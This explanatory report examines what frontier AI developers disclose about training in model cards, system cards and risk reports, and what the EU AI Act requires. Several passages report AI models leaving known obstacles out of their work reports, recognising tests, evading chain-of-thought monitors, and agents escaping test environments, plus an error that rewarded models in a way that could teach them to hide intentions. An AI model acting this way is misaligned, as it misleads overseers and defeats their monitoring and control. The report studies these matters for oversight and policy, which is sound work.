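# How much detail frontier AI developers should disclose in model documentation

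## What do model cards and system cards contain?

A model card describes a single AI model, including its intended uses, its test results and where it fails. A system card is longer and also covers the product around the model, its safeguards and the developer's judgement of the risks at release. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually publish one or the other when they release a model. They decide most of the contents themselves, including how much to reveal about how they trained the model.

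### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. An algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly measuring the error in the model's predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it, over an enormous number of examples.

Developers first gather text, images and code, largely from the web. They filter out what they do not want (spam, duplicates, private information, sometimes dangerous knowledge) and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. In pre-training, the model then processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised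 chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or a program that checks, for example, whether a maths answer matches the known solution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper on detecting training data, calls such a program a "deterministic rule-based verifier". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly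 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, including by writing out a chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering).

Finally, the developer builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window and web access. The developer adds some safeguards only at this stage, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. It may also resume training after release to fix a problem or update the model.

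Training details are facts about how a model was trained. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the easiest place to see the different kinds, because its team published the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Olmo 3 is not a frontier model. The team puts the chip time for its larger version at about $2.75 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Still, a frontier developer could report most of the same kinds of detail, with larger numbers.

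| Stage | Kind of training detail | Example from the larger Olmo 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources and cut-off dates | 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up to the end of 2024 |
| Data | Filters | Rules against spam, adult sites and non-English pages, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion |
| Data | Removal of duplicates | A further cut to 9.7 billion documents |
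| Data | Handling of personal information | Removal of 4.9% of a collection of academic PDFs |
| Pre-training | Data mix | 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% computer code, 2.6% mathematical web pages, with other web pages making up most of the rest |
| Pre-training | Settings | A peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0006, in batches of 8 million tokens |
| Pre-training | Compute and time | About 47 days on up to 1,024 chips |
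| Pre-training | Order of stages | 5.5 trillion tokens of general data, then material richer in maths, code and questions, then long documents |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning examples and who wrote them | About 2.25 million examples, some 86,000 of them on safety; other AI models wrote many of the answers |
| Post-training | Preference pairs | 200,000 prompts, each with a better answer from a large model and a worse one from a small model |
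| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and graders | Roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and chat; programs grade some answers and a language model grades others |
| Throughout | Choice between versions | Four fine-tuning runs at different learning rates, then a merger of two of the resulting models |
| Throughout | Errors and accidents | At least a day of reinforcement learning lost to instability |
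| After release | Further training | 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 |

### Datasheets and the original model card

A datasheet covers only the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. Their version is a set of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, what errors it contains, and whether its creators kept the raw data after cleaning it.

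Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for both the creators and the users of datasets. Creators should go through the questions before collecting any data, so that they can change their plans if necessary. Users need the answers to judge whether a dataset suits their task. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that researchers without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to rebuild it. They did not offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, and they warned that filling one in could expose a company to legal risk, including the accidental release of proprietary information. In trials, product teams filling in datasheets tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them among the other questions.

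A datasheet comes close to full disclosure for one ingredient. It has nothing on what a developer then did with the data.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, moved the attention to the trained model. Their paper, which appeared at a conference in January 2019, responded to a particular kind of failure. Commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came to light only once the systems were in use. The remedy was a card of one or two pages with nine sections:

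1. Model details: developer, date, version, type, licence and some information on training algorithms.
2. Intended use, and uses the developer rules out.
3. Factors, such as age, skin type or lighting, that may change performance.
4. Metrics, with the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation data, on which the developer tested the model.
6. Training data.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
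8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

The expected readers included engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people whom a model's decisions affect. These readers mostly needed test results by group, which the card provides for in detail. It calls for much less information about training. According to the template, information about training data may be impossible to provide in practice, in which case basic figures on its make-up are enough. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that nobody should read the model details section as "a requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques".

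Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector names only one public collection of celebrity photographs in its training data entry. Their card for a classifier of toxic comments describes the data as proprietary, but names Wikipedia and the New York Times among the sources and gives the definition of "toxic" that the labellers used. The model card's design therefore let developers withhold training details from the start. This was a sensible choice for a document meant to tell buyers about problems such as a smile detector that often detects smiles on older men who are not smiling. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they wanted outside audits alongside it.

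### What changed with general-purpose models

The format suited models with one job. The smile detector's card could list its intended uses (cartoon smiles on photographs, descriptions for blind people), exclude emotion detection, and report four error rates by age and gender. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and holds conversations. Developers can't list its uses completely enough to test against the list, or summarize its performance in one error rate, so they tend to report scores on a range of benchmarks instead.

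The 2019 format's training entries are even less adequate for frontier models. Two lines were enough for a model trained on one public dataset. Of the fourteen kinds of detail in the table above, those about data fit the format, but the graders, preference pairs, order of stages and accidents would all have to go in one line about training algorithms under model details.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, against 43 ethical requirements. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025. All ten gave some information on the quality of the data, the training process or the results, but the study counts these as a single requirement, so a card could meet it while revealing very little about training. Four of the praised cards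 assessed the risks of use, but only two of the trending ones did. Developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability and said little about fairness, which model cards were originally meant to reveal. The sample is small and covers downloadable models, not the leading commercial ones.

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), finds that larger developers produce very different documents from the same template. Google, OpenAI and Meta all cited the 2019 paper as their model. Yet Meta gave percentages for each source of training data for its first LLaMA model, then mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data for Llama 2. NTIA objects that readers cannot tell from such a gap whether the developer lacked the information or chose not to share it. The objection is fair, and making the card longer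 would not be enough to meet it.

### System cards, technical reports and risk reports

Meta introduced the system card in 2022 because a document about a model alone does not explain what happens to a user. The same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta, most of which explain to lay readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

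OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card" for something rather different. Their system cards describe at length a model's capabilities, the safety tests before release, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave and, in OpenAI's case, evaluations by outside groups. OpenAI argued to NTIA that harm depends partly on factors outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and that outsiders can reasonably expect information on these. Google keeps the name "model card" for its Gemini models, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", so readers can't infer much about a document's contents from its title. The frontier system card did shift the emphasis to tests and safeguards, with training covered only as background, if at all.

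Training details traditionally appear in a technical report, which researchers write for other researchers and which often accompanies a card. These reports vary widely in how much they disclose. The Olmo 3 report gives learning rates and the days lost during training, whereas in its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

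Risk reports are a newer type of document that grew out of frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. A risk report applies a framework to actual models. It describes what dangerous capabilities the developer found, what safeguards are in place and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Risk reports overlap with system cards, since Anthropic's system cards already include tests that follow its framework. Training details belong in a risk report when they support the developer's judgement about risk. For example, a developer that relies on having filtered weapons-related texts out of its training data has much more reason to describe the filter than the batch size.

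### What, to whom and when

Arguments about disclosure often fail to distinguish between publishing information, filing it with a regulator, and handing it over after an accident. Someone who demands that developers "disclose their reward design" may want any of the three, and each has different drawbacks.

Developers choose which topics like those in the table to cover, and how much detail to give on each. For example, a developer can say only "We filtered the data", or it can release a working copy of the filter.

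Developers can disclose different amounts to different audiences. NTIA suggests that they could give the public a short label and give government confidential information about large training runs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already works in tiers. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies that sign the code provide their documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and to businesses building on the model within 14 days of a request. They must publish a summary of the training content, but the public may otherwise get part of the documentation, a summary of it or nothing. Concern about trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish the details of how a model was made, but a weaker reason not to show them to an inspector under a duty of confidence.

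The timing of documentation gets the least attention. Datasheets are meant to be filled in while the work is going on. Model cards are published with the model, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new one for every new version. A document published at release doesn't help anyone concerned about a model that a company is already using internally before then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know least about this internal use. The document also goes out of date if training continues, as training did for three weeks after the first Olmo 3 release.

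There are two main positions on what developers should disclose. One is that they should disclose everything. Ettinger and colleagues argue for opening the whole "model flow", including every data point and intermediate version, chiefly because other researchers can then trace a model's behaviour back to its training text and intervene at any stage. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how open a release is, likewise calls for a data card that covers all of the data preparation.

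The other position is risk-based disclosure, which holds that developers should reveal the training details that are critical to safety and may withhold the rest. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) leans this way, scoring safety-critical information more heavily than technical specifications. Giving some facts extra weight is milder than leaving the others out, but both require knowing which facts are critical. That is fairly easy for test results, since a test of whether a model helps with weapons is clearly about safety. For a learning rate or a data mix, somebody would have to show that changing it affects how safely the model behaves.

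## What do frontier developers publish and withhold about training?

In March 2023, OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, but left out almost everything about how it had made the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer (the usual design for language models), trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then trained further with human feedback. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the rest, including the model's size and training compute. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI had disclosed far more, including the number of weights (175 billion) and each dataset's share of the training mix.

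Frontier developers have mostly followed the GPT-4 pattern since then, publishing a lot about how a model performs in tests and little about the choices made in training it. The most interesting exceptions are disclosures of mistakes.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored developers on their openness since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out 100 indicators, each a specific question such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Thirty-two of the original indicators covered the data, labour, compute and other resources that go into a model, 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same questions, but *The 2025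 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed many of them.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public sources; companies could contest their scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports they wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies in their own reports; the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

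The means are easy to overinterpret because much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. Companies had to write a report, which led them to disclose information they had never published before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these disclosures were easy to make. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

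The fall in 2025 also has more than one cause. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that the team added indicators and made several old ones stricter. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and none of the four wrote its own report. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations), energy use and emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Mistral, which wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. The missing report can't fully explain Mistral's drop, because Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only 5.

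Wan and colleagues found companies least open about training data, training compute, and how people use the finished models and the effects of that use. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This overlap directly affects safety claims, because a good score means much less if the model was trained on the questions.

The team scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very good one. IBM scored 95, which shows that a large commercial company can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do all of the top three companies, so its score may be weak evidence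 about companies racing to build the most capable model.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its training either. The team scored downloadable models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and the three companies averaged 30. Anyone can run such a model and study its behaviour without learning what data the developer trained it on.

The index has two weaknesses as a guide to which training details to disclose. Every indicator counts for one point, whatever its importance for safety. Of the 34 indicators on resources in the 2025 edition, 29 are about data and compute, which leaves five for everything else about development. A company could therefore say nothing about its graders or the order of its training stages and lose few points. The results are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)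 lists the models behind the scores, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, all of which their developers have since replaced. The official page still presents the December 2025 paper as the current edition.

### How xAI came both last and near the top

*AI Transparency Atlas* rates some of the same companies very differently. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. The Atlas puts xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, together with Microsoft and Anthropic.

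In the first part of the Atlas study, researchers took 100 model cards from Hugging Face and rated 11 categories of information on each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% had something on bias or on uses the developer rules out. About 20% covered interpretability (how far people can explain the model's inner workings). The safety coverage was often superficial.

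So there was a gap between technical and safety information, though one caption in the study overstates it. The caption describes safety-critical categories as "often" below 50%, but by the study's own figures only interpretability was that rare. The gap also doesn't carry over to frontier models. Most models on Hugging Face can be downloaded and inspected by anyone, so there is little point in hiding their architecture. The leading companies can keep theirs secret, and they are under pressure to show that they have tested for danger. When the Atlas researchers looked at frontier documents separately, they found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 and very detailed reporting on tests in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5.

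In the second part, the researchers automated the scoring. Their program searched public sources for information about 50 models, and three language models voted on how complete it was under each heading. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Together, the 50 models lost the most points for missing information about deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 (four per model).

The weights given to each heading largely explain xAI's result. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of an Atlas score, while training data makes up 15% and hardware, software and energy another 5%. A developer could in principle leave the training data and hardware, software and energy headings blank and still reach 80%. No heading covers rewards or graders. The two studies also covered different sets of models, and a vote among language models may produce higher scores than a team of researchers would.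 Still, a company can score well on "transparency" while revealing almost nothing about training if the scoring scheme mostly covers tests.

### What recent cards cover

Developers also give training less space in their cards than they give test results. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training takes up at most two pages (6 and 7). The section on monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought and watching its actions, takes up 28. The card includes some material on training elsewhere, including about a page on training the model's "alignment values", but most of the card is about test results.

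Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. The executive summary of the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 introduces the contents as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations" and then covers weapons, AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, and work as an agent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed review of the system card for the company's newest models, covers training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". A June article on those models' predecessors, *Behold Mythos!*, reports that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built them.

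Press reports give some idea of what other recent documents contain. The Polish article *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* (Geekweek) covers the version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, and the Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース8選* (FORSMILE, 2026) covers the card for Mistral's latest open-weight model. The table combines these with the Atlas study's descriptions of 2025 documents from Google, xAI and Meta. At least one of those companies, Google, has since released a newer model, Gemini 4.

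| Model and date | Coverage of training | Other main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Up to two pages on data and training; about a page on training alignment values | Refusals, jailbreaks, honesty, alignment, monitorability |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | A section on data and training; Geekweek reports filtering to reduce personal information and reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it answers | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, changes in behaviour since GPT-6 Astra |
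| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of weights, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed | Precautions against misuse |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | A short summary, which Mowshowitz calls "usual" | Biological and cyber risks, safeguards, agents, model welfare |
| Google, Gemini 3 (2025) | Sections on training data and architecture | Safety evaluations, sustainability |
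| xAI, Grok 4.1 (2025) | Some information on data and training | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Detail on fine-tuning; environmental footprint | Safeguards, critical risks |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 4 (October 2026, open weights) | FORSMILE gives about 1 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token | Length of text the model can handle |
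| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 (2025, fully open) | Data, filters, settings, compute, graders and accidents | Test results |

A heading such as "training data" can cover very different amounts of information. OpenAI says that it filters out personal information, which tells readers the filter's purpose. The Olmo 3 team also reported how much its filter removed and released the code. An outsider who knows only a filter's purpose can't judge whether it worked or whether the developer weakened it for the next model.

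Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's card on how GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol compare with GPT-6 Astra. Both new models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI changed when the two models refuse high-risk requests after finding them easier to jailbreak. These admissions are useful, but apart from the new refusal boundaries, they describe changes in the models' behaviour and not the changes in training that may have caused them. A regulator or researcher who wanted to prevent similar changes in future models would need to know what changed in training.

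OpenAI may have become more open about its training curves. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal curves in November 2026. He also called on developers to adopt a common measure of how well their models predict text, as a way of pacing development. Outsiders could learn something from such curves about how fast capabilities are growing, but not much about the data or the rewards used in training.

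So longer cards mostly contain more tests. That is a reasonable use of the space, since a test for dangerous capabilities is more useful to most readers than a learning rate. But a longer card isn't evidence that a developer has become more open about training. Some of the most important training information has appeared in other documents. Anthropic, for example, also publishes risk reports, and its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of the August 2026 report. Marking a redaction at least addresses NTIA's objection to unexplained gaps.

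### Anthropic's errors with the chain of thought

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in training Claude Mythos Preview had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. Developers try to avoid this because rewards that depend on a model's written reasoning can teach it to keep signs of bad intentions out of that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post from an AI safety organisation, describes this and two earlier incidents.

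The 8% error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It affected tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems, according to a passage quoted in a comment under the post. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's chain of thought in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen Claude Opus 4's chain of thought. Redwood Research attributes this first case to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to prevent it. It credits Anthropic and METR, which evaluates frontier models, with clarifying what had happened.

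Anthropic reported the 8% error in an update on alignment risk, the smaller error in the Opus 4.6 system card, and the Opus 4 case in a pilot risk report. A customer who read the Opus 4.6 card at release would have learned about the smaller error but not the 8% error, which Anthropic had yet to notice. A rule about what to include in a card at release could not have fixed this, so Anthropic would have to amend the card later. It can do so quickly. One day after the date on its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it logged several corrections, including the removal of a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6.

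Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort by having someone inspect 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of samples contain the chain of thought, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss it is about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of samples or less, the same check would have failed at least 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests a test that developers could run at a large scale, in which they change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it acknowledges that it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

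The effect on the models is less certain. Redwood Research says the exposure makes it significantly less confident in the chain of thought as a guide to the model's intentions, but notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of these models didn't rely much on reading the chain of thought. One contributor, Ryan, thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that these accidents aren't the main reason. Redwood commends Anthropic for reporting the errors.

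This example is good evidence for disclosing training details selectively. The facts that mattered were which models the error affected, what share of episodes it reached, and when in training it happened. None of these would help a competitor build a better model. They also wouldn't appear in a faithful description of Anthropic's intended method, which was to keep the chain of thought away from the graders. A useful disclosure would cover what the developer checked as well as what it planned, such as "we inspected this many samples and found no exposure". Otherwise, readers of a card that mentions no errors can't tell whether there were none, nobody looked, or the developer chose not to mention them.

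Redwood Research praises OpenAI for apparently not using its models' chains of thought to determine rewards in training. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders seeing the chains of thought could cause such a change, but so could other things, and outsiders can't identify the cause from the test result alone.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the date of release

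Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after people had started using the model. Google later submitted a transparency report on Gemini 2.5 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

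Google's explanation has some logic, since a developer may still be changing an experimental model and an early card could soon be wrong. But the risks to users and the public depend on who can use the model and what it can do, and calling it "experimental" changes neither. If the label is enough to postpone a card, the developer can also choose how long to postpone it.

Staged releases have since made a model's release date harder to identify. According to FORSMILE, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and offered it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a list of new models, dates Carbon's release to 10 November. A requirement to publish documentation "at release" would have to specify whether that means when the first outside users get access or when the model becomes generally available, which were almost two weeks apart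 for Carbon.

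## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

The European Union requires developers to record many details of how they trained a model but to publish only a few. Regulators and business customers can get more details in confidence. In the United States, California requires a public summary of training data, while the state laws written for frontier models deal mainly with how developers assess and manage risk. The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement.

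### The four duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider of such a model four duties:

1. Write technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents.
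2. Give "downstream providers", the businesses that build the model into their own systems, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Annex XII lists the minimum contents.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template.

The duty to disclose information to business customers explicitly leaves room for developers to protect trade secrets. The duty to disclose to officials has no such clause, but officials must keep whatever they receive confidential, as drug regulators also do.

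Annex XI covers training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the compute and the energy used. It also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly models as capable as the most advanced on the market, to describe their evaluation strategies, their adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

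Downstream providers get much less information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* mostly covers how to use the model, such as its intended tasks, licence, inputs and outputs. The only training details it includes are the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. The Commission can amend both annexes without a new law if technology changes.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence is free and open and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A developer can therefore qualify without publishing anything about its training method. It would not have to give regulators technical documentation, but must still publish the summary of training content. The potential harm is limited because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, where an undisclosed training problem could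 do the most damage.

### Who sees which part of the Model Documentation Form

The Act does not specify exactly how much detail developers must disclose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides much of that guidance. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The Code's Model Documentation Form has boxes beside each item to show who may receive it. The boxes for training details are marked as follows.

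| Training detail | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training stages, methods and what the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and broad sources, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
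| How the developer obtained, selected and labelled data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | A range, such as one to three months | No |
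| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

The Form shows that tiered disclosure can be quite fine-grained. Developers give one office a precise figure for compute, give another only an order of magnitude, and give customers neither. The drafters evidently thought that a less precise number would meet most readers' needs while revealing less to competitors.

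The Form is much weaker on how training works. It recommends 400 words for the whole training process and another 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. Its sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then goes through a dataset of human preferences ten times. The heading about what the model is "designed to optimise for" comes closest to covering reward design. The Form has no field for who or what did the grading, for failed runs or for errors such as Anthropic's accidental exposure of the chain of thought. Developers could write more than the recommended lengths, but nothing in the Form encourages them to.

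Officials also receive information from the Form only on request. The AI Office must specify the items it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. Signatories must keep the Form up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

### Model reports for the most advanced models

Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code also write a Safety and Security Model Report. They send it to the AI Office, without waiting for a request, by the time they place the model on the EU market. They may redact only what national security law requires them to. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately supply an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. Under the Code, even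 with a three-week delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the AI Office would still have the main safety argument from the start, as long as an "experimental" release counts as placing a model on the market.

A Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of the training method and data, along with how they differ from those of the developer's other models. Further training details come in where they affect risk, and here the Code is surprisingly specific:

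- When developers describe the limits of a safety measure, the Code's example is training on samples of bad behaviour, which may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.
- Developers report changes that affect how well safeguards work, for example if people can no longer follow a model's chain of thought as easily.
- They report training techniques that make it much easier to spread training across many locations.
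- They outline the techniques they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

This is close to risk-based disclosure, but it relies heavily on the developer's own judgement of what matters. The Code requires a developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. Anthropic could argue that its error with the chain of thought did not meet this test, because its safety case rested mainly on other evidence. The Code's example about legibility supports the opposite conclusion. Under such a rule, a developer that rests its safety case on less evidence also has fewer errors to report.

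The public is entitled to a summary of the Model Report, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may take out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to make an initial report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The final report must give the root causes, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The Code doesn't list training as a possible cause, though its wording is broad enough to include it.

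### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. If these fail, it can demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce risks, or have the model taken off the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

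The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to specify the information wanted and the deadline, and to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These fines are especially important for confidential documents, because researchers and journalists can't check those documents for mistakes.

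The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

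According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the largest companies had answered the first questions and the AI Office was reviewing their replies. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had been filing incident reports. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing.

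The questions she described concern incidents, testing and monitoring. They don't show that the AI Office has used its right to see how these companies train their models. The training documentation could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. On either reading, the AI Office may have no documents about a dangerous model until something has gone wrong.

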